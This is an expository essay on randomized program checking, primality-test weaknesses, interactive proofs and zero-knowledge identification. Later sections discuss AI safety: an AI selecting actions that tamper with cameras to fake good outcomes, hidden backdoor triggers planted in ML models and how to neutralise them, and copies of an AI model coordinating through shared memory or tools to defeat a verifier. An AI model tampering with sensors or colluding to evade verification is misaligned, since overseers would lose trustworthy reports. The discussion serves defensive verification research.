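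Suppose a program $P$ should compute this function but gives wrong answers on 5 of the 100 inputs, including 42. To find $f(42)$, the tester draws a random $r$ from 0 to 99 and computes $P(42+r) - P(r)$. If $r = 83$, the first input is 125, which wraps around to 25. If $P$ is right on both 25 and 83, it returns 75 and 81. The difference is −6, which wraps around to 94, the last two digits of $7 \times 42$, so the tester has the right answer without running $P$ on 42.

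In general, let the program be wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. Since $r$ is uniformly random, $P(r)$ is wrong with probability $\delta$. The input $x + r$ is also uniformly random, because for every target $z$ exactly one value of $r$, namely $z - x$, leads to it. So $P(x+r)$ is wrong with probability $\delta$ too. The two inputs depend on each other, but the probability that at least one answer is wrong is still at most the sum,

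$$\delta + \delta = 2\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, each round gives the right answer at least 90% of the time, and the majority answer over eleven rounds is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time. $\delta$ must be below ¼ so that each round is right more than half the time.

The bound holds for every $x$, because $x + r$ is spread evenly over all inputs whatever $x$ is. It holds even if an adversary chooses which inputs are faulty and then demands the answer for the worst of them. But the adversary must not be able to predict $r$, because they could then pick an $x$ for which $x + r$ is faulty.

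This also works against the combination lock. A tester is unlikely to find a planted fault that affects one input in 10,000, but a user who corrects each answer this way has at most a 0.02% chance per round of getting the faulty result, even if the attacker supplies the trigger as $x$.

### Testing whether the program is usually right

The correction relies on $\delta$ being small, so the tester has to establish that first. Warmbrand (2003) observes in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that comparing the program with a second one is risky, because a common mistake in one is likely to be in the other too. The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test instead compares the program with itself, by drawing random $x$ and $y$ and checking whether $P(x) + P(y) = P(x+y)$.

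Let $\rho$ be the fraction of pairs on which this check fails. MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* prove that if $\rho$ is below 1/16, the program agrees with some linear function on all but at most a $2\rho$ fraction of inputs. For a given $x$, each $y$ gives an estimate $P(x+y) - P(y)$ of the function's value at $x$, and the check fails exactly when that estimate differs from $P(x)$. If 3% of all pairs fail, at most 6% of the $x$ values can have half or more of their estimates differ from $P(x)$. For every other $x$, most estimates equal $P(x)$. The longer part of the proof shows that taking the most common estimate at each $x$ gives an exactly linear function.

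A program with $\rho$ of 5% or more passes 100 checks in a row at most 0.6% of the time. However, $\rho$ must be below some limit to guarantee that the program is close to a linear function. The notes give an example by Don Coppersmith, in arithmetic modulo a large power of 3. His function returns 0 if its input is a multiple of 3, 1 if the input is one more than a multiple of 3, and −1 if it is one less. The check fails on only 2/9 of pairs, but the closest linear function, which is always zero, differs from his function on two thirds of inputs.

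A program that always returns zero passes every check, because the zero function is also linear. Warmbrand therefore describes a second test, which compares the program's outputs on neighboring inputs. For the function in the example, $P(z+1)$ should exceed $P(z)$ by 7 at nearly every random $z$.

Other functions need a different rule. To correct a program that multiplies $x$ by $y$ modulo a number, the tester splits each factor into two random parts, $x = x_1 + x_2$ and $y = y_1 + y_2$, and adds the program's answers for the four products $x_1y_1$, $x_1y_2$, $x_2y_1$ and $x_2y_2$. If the program errs on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four answers are right at least ¾ of the time. The test Warmbrand gives for such a program needs about 6,900 rounds of the addition check and 192 of the neighbor check for 99% confidence. It passes programs that err on at most 1/864 of inputs and rejects those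 that err on 1/16 or more, but its result is not guaranteed for error rates in between.

### A program that remembers

All of this assumes that $P$ is a fixed function. Each input alone has the same distribution for every $x$, so it contains no information about $x$. But a program that stores $r$ can subtract it from $x + r$ to recover $x$.

Suppose the program answers correctly except when its current input exceeds the previous one by 42, when it adds 1 to the answer. A random input exceeds the previous one by 42 only one time in a hundred, so the program looks nearly perfect in tests. But a tester who tries to correct the answer for 42 triggers the fault in every round and almost always gets 95 instead of 94. Majority voting makes 95 even more likely, because the errors are all the same.

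If a program has memory, earlier questions can affect its later answers. As with any subject that has memory, resetting it between questions or using a separate copy for each prevents this. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* describes a related method with two provers, in which the verifier uses one to check that the other's answers don't depend on earlier questions. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, who invented the checking method, cover programs with memory in a separate paper, *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989).

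A tester may be unable to distinguish two hypotheses at all if an adversary can react to its questions. In *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (2021), an adversary watches the tester's questions to a function on strings of bits and deletes $t$ of the function's values after each one. If the tester asks at most $\log_2 t$ questions, or ten for $t = 1{,}024$, the adversary can delete the function's value at every sum of the points asked about so far, so the tester never sees a value that could contradict the addition rule that linear functions satisfy. The proof constructs a random linear function and a random function that is far from linear, and shows that the tester's records have exactly the same distribution for both.

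Secret randomness also helps when the tester asks more questions. The tester in *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) first asks for the values at $2k$ random points, then secretly picks $k$ of them and asks for the value at their sum. For $k = 10$, there are 184,756 ways to pick the points. An adversary that deletes 100 values after each of the first 20 questions deletes 2,000 in total, so it has about a 1% chance of having deleted the value at the chosen sum.

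### Prime numbers and predictable bases

A primality test checks whether a number is prime, and an attacker may have chosen that number. Cryptographic programs often need large primes, and a composite number that passes as prime can let the attacker who supplied it read messages that look secure.

The Fermat test relies on a theorem by Pierre de Fermat. If $n$ is prime and the number $a$, called the base, is not a multiple of $n$, then $a^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$. A tester picks a base and declares $n$ composite if the remainder is not 1.

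The number $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$ passes the test for every base that shares no factor with it. For such a base, Fermat's theorem gives $a^2 \equiv 1$ modulo 3, $a^{10} \equiv 1$ modulo 11 and $a^{16} \equiv 1$ modulo 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 modulo all three primes, and so modulo 561. Composite numbers that pass for every such base are called Carmichael numbers. Of the 560 bases from 1 to 560, 240 share a factor with 561, and 561 fails the test for those. But if a Carmichael number has only very large prime factors, a random base almost never shares a factor with it.

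The Miller–Rabin test also checks how the power reaches 1. It writes $n - 1 = 2^e d$ with $d$ odd, computes $a^d$ modulo $n$, and squares the result repeatedly. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1, so the sequence must start at 1 or contain −1 before it reaches 1. For $n = 561$ and base 2, the remainders of $2^{35}$, $2^{70}$, $2^{140}$ and $2^{280}$ are 263, 166, 67 and 1. The square of 67 is 1 although 67 is neither 1 nor −1, so 561 is composite.

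This test has exceptions too, but they vary with the base. The composite number $2047 = 23 \times 89$ passes for base 2. Here $n - 1 = 2 \times 1023$, and $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves remainder 1, so $2^{1023} = (2^{11})^{93}$ also leaves remainder 1. But $3^{1023}$ leaves remainder 1565, which shows that 2047 is composite. The number passes for 242 of the 2,046 possible bases. A tester who always uses base 2 will therefore never detect that it is composite, while one who draws ten bases at random will miss it about once in two billion attempts.

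Louis Monier and Michael Rabin proved that no odd composite number above 9 passes for more than a quarter of the bases. So $t$ rounds with independent random bases accept a composite with probability at most $(1/4)^t$, and 40 rounds lower this bound to $2^{-80}$, a common target in cryptography. The bound holds for every composite number, even one that an adversary picked because it passes for as many bases as possible.

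But the formula holds only for the average over bases. Each composite fails for at least three quarters of the bases, but a particular set of bases may miss some composites. An adversary who knows which bases the tester will use can look for a composite that passes for all of them. The formula's guarantee then no longer applies, however many rounds the tester runs.

### Failures in real libraries

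Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, examined the primality tests in widely used cryptographic libraries, and found composites that many of them accept:

| Library | How it chose the bases | Highest acceptance rate found for a composite | Response when the paper appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | At random, but only two for numbers of 1,300 bits or more | 1/16 | Default still weak against hostile input |
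| GNU GMP | In the same order every time for a given number | 100% for up to 15 rounds | No change |
| Mini-GMP | From one fixed sequence | 100% for up to 101 rounds | No change |
| JSBN | At random from the primes below 1,000 | 100% | No reply |
| Cryptlib | From the start of a list of primes | 100% | No change |
| LibTomMath, LibTomCrypt | From the start of a list of primes | 100% | Replacement planned |
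| WolfSSL | From the start of a list of primes | 100% | Pseudorandom bases, more rounds |

JSBN chose its bases at random from the primes below 1,000, but a composite number can pass the test for all of them, and then the random choice makes no difference. The tester needs to choose unpredictably from a set of bases, most of which would reveal that the number is composite.

OpenSSL chose its bases unpredictably, but it ran too few rounds for numbers supplied by an adversary. Its documentation gave an error rate below $2^{-80}$, which is right for large numbers that the user's own computer draws at random. Two rounds are enough for such numbers because composites that pass for many bases are so rare. But an adversary can deliberately supply one of these composites, and the error rate with two rounds is then $(1/4)^2 = 1/16$.

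Java's library had no such failure for numbers of 100 bits or more. It combines Miller–Rabin with the Lucas test. Albrecht and colleagues recommend one such combination, Baillie–PSW. No composite number is known to pass it, though nobody has proved that none exists. The developers of the Botan library adopted it and increased the number of rounds. Bouncy Castle's developers replaced its check of certain cryptographic parameters with a list of approved parameters.

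The OpenSSL developer Roeckx (2018), in *Is this still relevant to OpenSSL?*, wrote that the project had clarified its documentation for untrusted input and increased the number of rounds, though work on the increase had begun before the paper. Massimo and Paterson, who had co-written the paper, then designed a replacement in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (2020), which the OpenSSL developers adopted for version 3.0. It reduces the error probability to at most $2^{-128}$ for every input, the level that 64 random rounds guarantee. Apple's Miller–Rabin test also had a weakness. Apple switched to pseudorandom bases in iOS 12.1 and macOS 10.14.1, according to a public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2018-4398* (2019).

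### The Fermat test as a model of sensor tampering

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, uses the Fermat test to think about a different problem. Suppose an AI system chooses actions by predicting what cameras will show afterward, and people prefer actions after which the cameras show smiling faces. The system may predict smiling faces either because the people will really be happy or because someone will have tampered with the cameras.

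ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares two causes of good camera images, happy people and tampering, to two kinds of number that pass the Fermat test, primes and Carmichael numbers. Both kinds pass because $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ for every prime factor $p$ of $n$. This is trivial for a prime, whose only prime factor is itself, but it takes a series of coincidences for a Carmichael number. Such coincidences are rare among random numbers. But someone who searches for a number that passes the test and also has another property, one that is rare among primes and common among composites, may well end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for actions that lead to good camera images may select tampering, even if tampering was very rare in the system's training.

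ARC hopes that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be told apart by an efficient method, but gives only about a 20% chance that a usable version of this claim is true. The example doesn't refute the claim, because Miller–Rabin separates 561 from the primes with the same bases and little extra work by examining the intermediate remainders as well as the last one. ARC knows of no case where two mechanisms are clearly distinct but there is no known efficient way to distinguish them. It worries because the better test required a mathematical idea that people lacked until the 1970s, and nobody has an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the stronger one. An AI system might likewise learn to predict the camera images without anyone, including the system, having a method for recognizing tampering.

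### Repair without detection

Self-correction may make such a method unnecessary, at least for planted faults. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that a malicious developer can sometimes plant a cryptographically hidden trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a user can sometimes remove the trigger's effect even though it is hidden. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

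In one example, a tax authority buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The seller has built it so that a slight change in how an address is written makes the model classify a fraudulent return as honest. One existing defense, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many inputs close to the one in question and combines the answers. It fails here because the seller can make the model wrong on all the inputs near a chosen one without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. Self-correction instead runs the model on inputs spread over the entire range, where it is mostly right.

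The simple shift by $r$ doesn't work directly for models whose inputs are real numbers. Real numbers don't wrap around, so the shifted input may fall outside the permitted range, and its distribution depends on the input the attacker picked. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points on a line through that input, so that each point is uniformly distributed over the range when considered separately. If the true relationship is linear, the model's outputs at these two points determine the output at the attacker's input. The method repeats this and takes the median of the results.

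To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ for a model with $n$ input variables, the basic version of the correction requires the model to be within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For a hundred variables, that margin is 2,000 times smaller than $\delta$. However, the number of questions doesn't grow with $n$, and the correction needs no correctly labelled examples, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of examples that grows in proportion to $n$.

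Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which the user can check on random examples. For security, they also assume that the truth the model is supposed to predict is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of another class that includes shallow decision trees. This follows from arithmetic for sums modulo 100, but the tax authority would have to know that it holds for fraud.

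## Interactive proofs: the graph puzzle and coins the prover cannot see

Unlike self-correction, an interactive proof works even if the subject's answers depend on earlier questions. The subject, called the prover, tries to convince the tester, called the verifier, that a claim is true. The prover may remember everything, adapt its answers, lie, and compute without limit. The verifier is an ordinary computer that can toss coins. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a variant the same year.

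The standard example is a puzzle about graphs. A graph here is a set of numbered points, with lines without arrows joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. For example, suppose $G_1$ and $G_2$ each have six points, and the lines form a hexagon in $G_1$ and two separate triangles in $G_2$. Both graphs have six lines, and every point has two neighbors, but the graphs are not isomorphic because renumbering cannot split the hexagon into two pieces.

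Anyone can see this with six points, but twenty points have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ renumberings, too many for a verifier to try. A renumbering that turns one graph into the other is a short proof that the two are isomorphic, and a computer can check it immediately. When MIT OpenCourseWare recorded a lecture on the problem in 2020, nobody knew of a general way to write a short proof that two graphs are not isomorphic.

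Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to prove it by conversation. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, set out the protocol in three steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick $G_1$ or $G_2$, renumbers its points at random, and sends the resulting graph $H$ to the prover.
2. The prover answers which of the two graphs $H$ came from.
3. The verifier accepts the round if the answer is right.

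For completeness, suppose $G_1$ and $G_2$ are not isomorphic. Then $H$ is isomorphic only to the graph the verifier picked, because if it were isomorphic to both, $G_1$ and $G_2$ would be isomorphic to each other. A prover with enough computing power can therefore identify the verifier's choice every time.

For soundness, suppose the claim is false, and let $\sigma$ be a renumbering that turns $G_1$ into $G_2$. Let $\pi$ be the verifier's random renumbering. A verifier who picked $G_2$ sends $\pi(G_2) = \pi(\sigma(G_1))$. As $\pi$ runs through all $n!$ renumberings, so does the combination "first $\sigma$, then $\pi$", and it meets each one exactly once. (The shifted input $x + r$ in self-correction was uniformly random for the same reason.) The verifier therefore sends a uniformly random renumbering of $G_1$ in either case, and

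$$\Pr(H \mid G_1 \text{ picked}) = \Pr(H \mid G_2 \text{ picked}) \quad \text{for every } H.$$

Whatever the prover does with $H$, its answer is right with probability ½. Over twenty rounds with fresh coins and fresh renumberings, it gets every answer right with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576.

### The prover's side of the puzzle

When the graphs are isomorphic, the prover faces two observationally equivalent hypotheses, "the verifier picked $G_1$" and "the verifier picked $G_2$". A cleverer prover would be no better at telling them apart, and this protects the verifier. The prover may know the verifier's entire program and have studied a million earlier rounds, but it still lacks the result of one coin toss, which is independent of $H$ (Sudan and Oshman, 2009, *Lecture 15*).

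When the graphs are not isomorphic, anyone with enough computing power can determine the coin from the same message. The total variation distance between the two distributions of $H$ is 0 if the claim is false and 1 if it is true, so the prover's computing power helps it only when the claim is true. The verifier doesn't need that power because it only has to shuffle a graph and remember a bit.

The wine tasting works in a similar way, but there a fraud might notice something the host overlooked, such as the temperature of the glass. In the graph protocol, a theorem about renumberings guarantees that the two distributions are equal, provided the verifier shuffles properly. If a poor shuffle leaves a total variation distance of 0.1 in each round, a cheating prover can be right 55% of the time, and it survives twenty rounds about once in 156,000 attempts instead of once in a million. Adding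 a few more rounds brings the cheater's chance back down to one in a million.

The same protocol can check a computer program that decides whether graphs are isomorphic. Suppose the program reports that $G_1$ and $G_2$ are not isomorphic. The tester secretly picks one of them, shuffles it into $H$, and asks the program whether $G_1$ and $H$ are isomorphic. A correct program answers yes exactly when the tester picked $G_1$. If the report was wrong, $H$ does not reveal which graph the tester picked, so the program passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$. As Arora and Barak stress, passing supports the program's answer only for this pair of graphs. But the bound holds for any strategy, even if the program stores earlier questions, which was enough to defeat self-correction.

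### Doing without the secret

A prover who sees the coin passes every round by repeating the result, whether or not the graphs are isomorphic, so the verifier learns nothing. The same happens if the coin toss comes from a random-number generator whose starting value the prover knows, because the prover can then compute the toss.

Interactive proofs do not need secret coins, even though the graph puzzle makes them look essential. In Babai's variant, the verifier is called Arthur, the prover is called Merlin, and Merlin can see Arthur's coins. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that Arthur can still establish everything that a verifier with private coins can, using at most two more messages.

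For the graph puzzle, the conversion starts by counting the graphs that the verifier might send, which are the renumbered versions of $G_1$ and those of $G_2$. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are not isomorphic, these two collections do not overlap. If they are isomorphic, the collections are the same, and the total is half as large. When every renumbering produces a different graph, the total is $2 \cdot n!$ in the first case and $n!$ in the second. The prover can therefore defend its claim that the graphs are not isomorphic by showing that the set of possible graphs is large.

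Symmetric graphs need a correction. Turning a hexagon by one step renumbers its points but leaves the same lines, so the 720 renumberings of six points give only 60 different hexagons. Arora and Barak's remedy is to count pairs, each consisting of a version of the graph and a renumbering that leaves that version unchanged. The number of pairs is always $n!$:

| Graph on six points | Different versions | Renumberings that leave a version unchanged | Pairs |
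|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| Two triangles | 10 | 72 | 720 |

The set for the hexagon and the triangles thus has 1,440 members. For two isomorphic graphs on six points it would have 720.

### Measuring a set with a random hash

A set of size $2 \cdot n!$ soon becomes too large to list, so the verifier estimates its size from random samples, using a hash function that assigns every possible pair to one of a limited number of slots. For a claimed size of 1,440, Arora and Barak's rule gives 4,096 slots. The verifier draws a hash function and a slot at random and announces both. The prover must then name a member of the set that falls in that slot, and prove that it belongs by giving the renumbering that produces it from $G_1$ or $G_2$.

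If the set has 720 members, they occupy at most 720 slots, so the announced slot is occupied with probability at most $720/4096$, or 17.6%. If it is empty, no prover can answer.

If the set has 1,440 members, the prover succeeds more often, though some members may share a slot. The verifier draws the function from a family in which any two members land in slots as if by independent random choices. With $N$ members and $M$ slots, the expected number of members in the announced slot is $N/M$. Subtracting the probability that each pair of members lands there together gives a lower bound on the probability that the slot is occupied:

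$$\frac{N}{M} - \frac12\left(\frac{N}{M}\right)^2 = 0.352 - 0.062 = 0.290.$$

An honest prover thus succeeds in at least 29% of rounds and a cheating one in at most 17.6%. If the verifier runs 1,000 rounds, each with a new function and slot, and requires at least 230 successes, it will reject an honest prover or accept a cheating one less than once in 10,000 times. This takes many more rounds than the private version, and an honest prover can fail by bad luck, although Arora and Barak mention a refinement in which it never does.

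The prover sees everything the verifier does but still cannot cheat, because the graphs determine the size of the set before the verifier draws a function and slot. The graphs correspond to the ledger in the audit. If the verifier used the same function and slot in every round, a false claim that passed once would pass every time.

The size of the set also measures how much the private version would have concealed. When the graphs are isomorphic, two settings of the private verifier's coins produce each possible message, one starting from $G_1$ and one from $G_2$, so the message hides which graph the verifier chose. When the graphs are not isomorphic, only one setting produces each message. Arora and Barak describe the public prover as proving that it would probably have convinced the private verifier.

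### What the public version costs the prover

In the private protocol, the honest prover only has to decide which of two graphs matches $H$, but in the public one it has to find a member of the set in a particular slot. For two graphs with twenty points, the set has about $4.9 \times 10^{18}$ members, and on average fewer than one of them falls in the slot. A prover that can only search has to go through nearly all the members.

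Goldwasser and Sipser could ignore the prover's extra work because they allowed the prover unlimited computing power. Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, showed that a general conversion cannot avoid this work if it uses the original prover and verifier only as black boxes, running them without examining how they work. The result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

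Some protocols can be converted to public coins while keeping the prover efficient. In *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, Arnon and Rothblum note that Vadhan's proof uses a specially built and arguably contrived protocol, and they look for conditions that allow an efficient conversion. One is that the verifier tosses so few coins that the prover can run through all the possible outcomes. They also prove a rough converse to Vadhan's result, showing that if a certain kind of one-way function does not exist, a broad class of protocols can be converted efficiently.

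Private coins therefore remain useful when the honest prover is a real computer, because they can let it defend true claims that it otherwise couldn't. They don't expand the range of claims that a prover with unlimited computing power can defend.

### A verifier that tosses no coins

A verifier that follows a fixed program with no random choices is predictable, so the prover can work out every question before the conversation starts. According to notes from the University of Washington, the prover can then write down the whole conversation and send it in one piece. The verifier checks that each question is the one its program would have produced, and that the program accepts at the end.

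Such a conversation exists exactly when the claim is true. The honest prover can produce one for any true claim, and if one existed for a false claim, a cheating prover could win by reading its answers from it. The written conversation is therefore an ordinary proof. NP is the class of claims that have short written proofs a computer can check quickly. A verifier without randomness can establish exactly the claims in NP, however many questions it asks.

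Randomness also adds nothing if the verifier must never accept a false claim, because any accepted conversation, together with the verifier's coin tosses, would then be a written proof. To go beyond NP, the verifier has to tolerate some chance of accepting a false claim, though it can make that chance arbitrarily small.

Angluin's algorithm is consistent with this, even though it learns a machine by asking questions that involve no randomness. Its questions work because the machine doesn't tailor its answers to the questions it will be asked. A prover might, so the verifier must make random choices that the prover can't predict, although they don't have to stay secret once made.

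### The sum-check protocol

The graph puzzle is a small part of what interactive proofs can do. In 1990 a group of computer scientists found a protocol for counting the solutions of a logical formula, using only public coins. Take the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $y$ or $z$)", where each variable is either true or false. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false turns it into a polynomial:

$$g(x,y,z) = (x + y - xy)(1 - y + yz).$$

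The polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding its values over all eight combinations gives the number of solutions, which is four. With a hundred variables, the sum would have about $10^{30}$ terms, far too many for the verifier to add. But the polynomial also has values when the variables are numbers other than 0 and 1, and the verifier can use those values to catch a lie.

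Suppose a cheating prover claims there are five solutions. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, and the verifier rejects any polynomial of higher degree than an honest prover would need.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over $y$ and $z$ alone, as a polynomial in $x$. The true answer is $2x + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Since these values must add up to the claimed total, the prover has to send something else, such as $x + 2$, which gives $2 + 3 = 5$.
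2. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and announces it. At $x = 37$ the prover's polynomial gives 39 and the true one gives 75. The prover now has to defend a new false claim, that the sum over $y$ and $z$ is 39 when $x = 37$.
3. The verifier asks for the sum over $z$ alone, as a polynomial in $y$. The prover has to lie again, and the verifier draws a random value for $y$.
4. Only $z$ is left. The verifier adds the values of $g$ at $z = 0$ and $z = 1$ by itself and compares the sum with the prover's last claim.

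A lying prover goes undetected only if one of the verifier's random numbers is a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the probability of this in the first draw is at most 1/101. The second polynomial has degree 2, so there can be two such points, and the probability is at most 2/101. In total, the verifier accepts the false claim at most about 3% of the time. In general, with $n$ variables and degree $d$, the bound is about $dn/p$ for a prime $p$. A prime near a billion would lower the 3% to about three in a billion.

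The verifier can safely announce each number because the prover has already sent its polynomial. If the prover could predict that the first number would be 37, it would send $85x + 61$ instead. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 61 and 45, which add up to 5 as required. Its value at 37 is 75, the true value. The prover's remaining claim would then be true, so it could answer honestly from there on.

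### How far one prover can take the verifier

The sum-check protocol lets a prover show that a formula has no solutions, a claim for which no short written proof is known in general. Adi Shamir extended the method to formulas of the form "for some $x$, for every $y$, for some $z$…", which can express whether the first player in a game has a winning strategy. His protocol turns each "for every" into a multiplication. Repeated multiplications would make the polynomials too large to send, so the protocol adds steps that lower their degree, using the fact that $x^2 = x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1.

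The result is the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. IP cannot be larger than PSPACE, because a computer with that much memory can work through all possible conversations one at a time and calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed.

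Arora and Barak call the theorem surprising because neither interaction nor randomness seems to achieve much alone. Interaction without randomness stays within NP. Many researchers expect that randomness without interaction adds nothing essential to efficient computation, a conjecture known as P = BPP. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the corresponding statement for computers with very little memory, but Aaronson (2026) noted in *Podcast about the Topic* that P = BPP was not among its results. Together, interaction and randomness reach PSPACE, which complexity theorists believe is far larger than NP.

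### A second prover in another room

The verifier can establish still more if it questions two provers who may agree on a complete strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the protocol. Arora and Barak compare this to police questioning two suspects in separate rooms.

The second prover makes it risky for the first to adapt its answers. Suppose the verifier asks the first prover ten questions and secretly picks one of them at random to ask the second. The second prover hears only that question, so its strategy for this run amounts to a table with one answer for each possible question. If any of the first prover's ten answers differs from the table, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/10. If this happens in each of fifty runs, the chance that the verifier never notices is at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

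To pass reliably, both provers have to answer from the same table. That table can be far too long to write down, but the verifier only has to ask for a few entries at random and check that they are consistent. With two provers, it can verify claims in the class NEXP, whose written proofs can be exponentially long. A smaller-scale version of this idea applies to ordinary proofs. By the PCP theorem, anyone can rewrite a proof of a claim in NP so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is.

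With two provers, secrecy becomes necessary again. If the verifier announced all its coins to both, each would know the other's question and could work out the other's answer from their agreed strategy. The pair could then act as a single prover, and the verifier could again check only claims in PSPACE.

Separate copies of one AI model might be able to fill this role. Developers already run many copies at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model proved a conjecture in graph theory with 64 subagents working in parallel. The copies' shared training does not in itself rule them out, since the theory lets provers agree on everything in advance. But agreement between copies is weak evidence of truth, because they may share a mistake, as two programs can. The guarantee comes from checks that a table of false answers would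 probably fail, and the verifier has to design those checks for the specific claim.

The copies must also be unable to coordinate once the questions begin. A shared memory, a common file or a tool that both can use would let one copy pass its question to the other. If the questions were predictable, each copy could work out the other's question without communicating. Physicists who test quantum devices can put them so far apart that no signal could pass between them before they answer, but copies of a model often run in the same data center, on software built to help them cooperate.

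A tester who controls the model may not need a second copy. Asking each question in a new conversation resets the model, as long as it keeps no memory between conversations and has no outside tools.

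## Proving identity by answering a challenge

An interactive proof shows that a claim is true. Similar protocols can show that whoever is answering holds a particular secret, such as the key to a car or a bank account.

Until the mid-1990s, car remote controls broadcast a fixed number. In *Protocols*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) describes "grabbers", devices that came onto the market around 1995 and recorded this number so that a thief could replay it once the owner had gone. Manufacturers lengthened the number from 16 to 32 bits and advertised over four billion codes. This stopped thieves who tried every code in turn, but a grabber could still record and replay the longer number.

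Carmakers then turned to challenge–response. The car sends a random number, the key encrypts it with a secret that both of them store, and the car checks the result. A recording helps a thief only if the car sends the same number again. With 32-bit challenges, a thief who has recorded 1,000 exchanges has the right answer about once in 4.3 million attempts. The thief may hear the challenge, which is a public coin, but he must not be able to predict it. If he could, he could send it to the key beforehand and record the answer.

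Freshness checks are easy to get wrong. Anderson describes an early prepayment electricity meter in South Africa that checked only that each code differed from the one before. A customer could buy two cheap codes and alternate between them forever.

Even in a good challenge–response system of this kind, the car stores the same secret as the key. This weakness hardly matters for a car, but with a passport or a credit card, whoever runs the checking device could use the stored secret to impersonate the holder.

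### The Fiat–Shamir scheme

Fiat and Shamir, in *How To Prove Yourself* (1986), removed this weakness with a scheme in which the verifier never has the secret. The scheme relies on arithmetic modulo $n$, the product of two large primes. Squaring a number modulo $n$ is easy, but finding a square root is as hard as factoring $n$.

In this example, the modulus is $n = 77 = 7 \times 11$, which is far too small for real use. The prover's secret is $s = 10$, and the public value is $v = s^2 = 100 \equiv 23 \pmod{77}$.

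1. The prover draws a random number $r$, say 13, and sends $x = r^2$. Since $169 = 2 \times 77 + 15$, this is 15. It serves as the commitment.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the challenge $e$, which is 0 or 1.
3. If $e = 0$, the prover answers $y = r = 13$. If $e = 1$, the prover answers $y = rs = 130$, which is 53 modulo 77.
4. The verifier checks that $y^2 = x v^e$ modulo 77. For $e = 0$, the square of 13 is indeed 15. For $e = 1$, both $53^2$ and $15 \times 23$ leave remainder 37.

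The verifier uses challenge 0, whose answer doesn't involve the secret, to catch provers who have prepared only for challenge 1.

### A cheat who knows the challenge

Suppose a cheat without the secret knows that the challenge will be 1. She picks her answer first, say $y = 6$, and works backward to the commitment:

$$x = \frac{y^2}{v} = \frac{36}{23} = 25 \pmod{77}.$$

Dividing by 23 modulo 77 means multiplying by 67, because $23 \times 67 = 1541$ leaves remainder 1. She sends 25, receives the challenge 1 and answers 6. The verifier finds that $25 \times 23 = 575$ leaves remainder 36, which is $6^2$, and accepts. If she knows that the challenge will be 0, her task is even easier, because an honest prover doesn't use the secret in that case either.

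A cheat who has to guess the challenge therefore passes half the time. To do better, she would need an answer $y_0$ to challenge 0 and an answer $y_1$ to challenge 1 for the same $x$. But then $y_0^2 = x$ and $y_1^2 = xv$, so

$$\left(\frac{y_1}{y_0}\right)^2 = v,$$

and she has a square root of $v$, which is all the secret is. This actually happens in the example, because 25 is obviously the square of 5. The cheat can answer 5 to challenge 0 and 6 to challenge 1, and 6/5 is 32 modulo 77. The square of 32 is 1,024, which leaves remainder 23. She has found a different square root of $v$ from the prover's, and it works just as well. With an $n$ of several hundred digits, $x$ would almost never be a square that anyone could recognize.

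Twenty rounds lower the cheat's chance to about one in a million. Fiat and Shamir reached the same chance in four rounds by giving each card five secrets and sending five challenge bits at once. Each bit decides whether one of the secrets goes into the answer. They thought one in a million was low enough for most purposes, since a forger loses at least the card after a failed attempt. If a card costs \$1 to make, each success costs about a million dollars. For military use they suggested one in a billion. An impostor who tries 1,000 times a day would then succeed about once in 3,000 years.

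### Why the verifier learns nothing

The cheat's method also proves that the scheme reveals nothing about the secret. Anyone can fake a record of an exchange by choosing $e$ and $y$ at random and computing $x = y^2/v^e$. In a real exchange, $y$ is also uniformly random, because multiplying all the possible values of $r$ by $s$ only rearranges them, and $x$ follows from $y$ and $e$ by the same formula. Real and fake records therefore have the same distribution, so a verifier can learn nothing from a real record that he couldn't learn from one he wrote himself. Cryptographers call such a protocol zero-knowledge.

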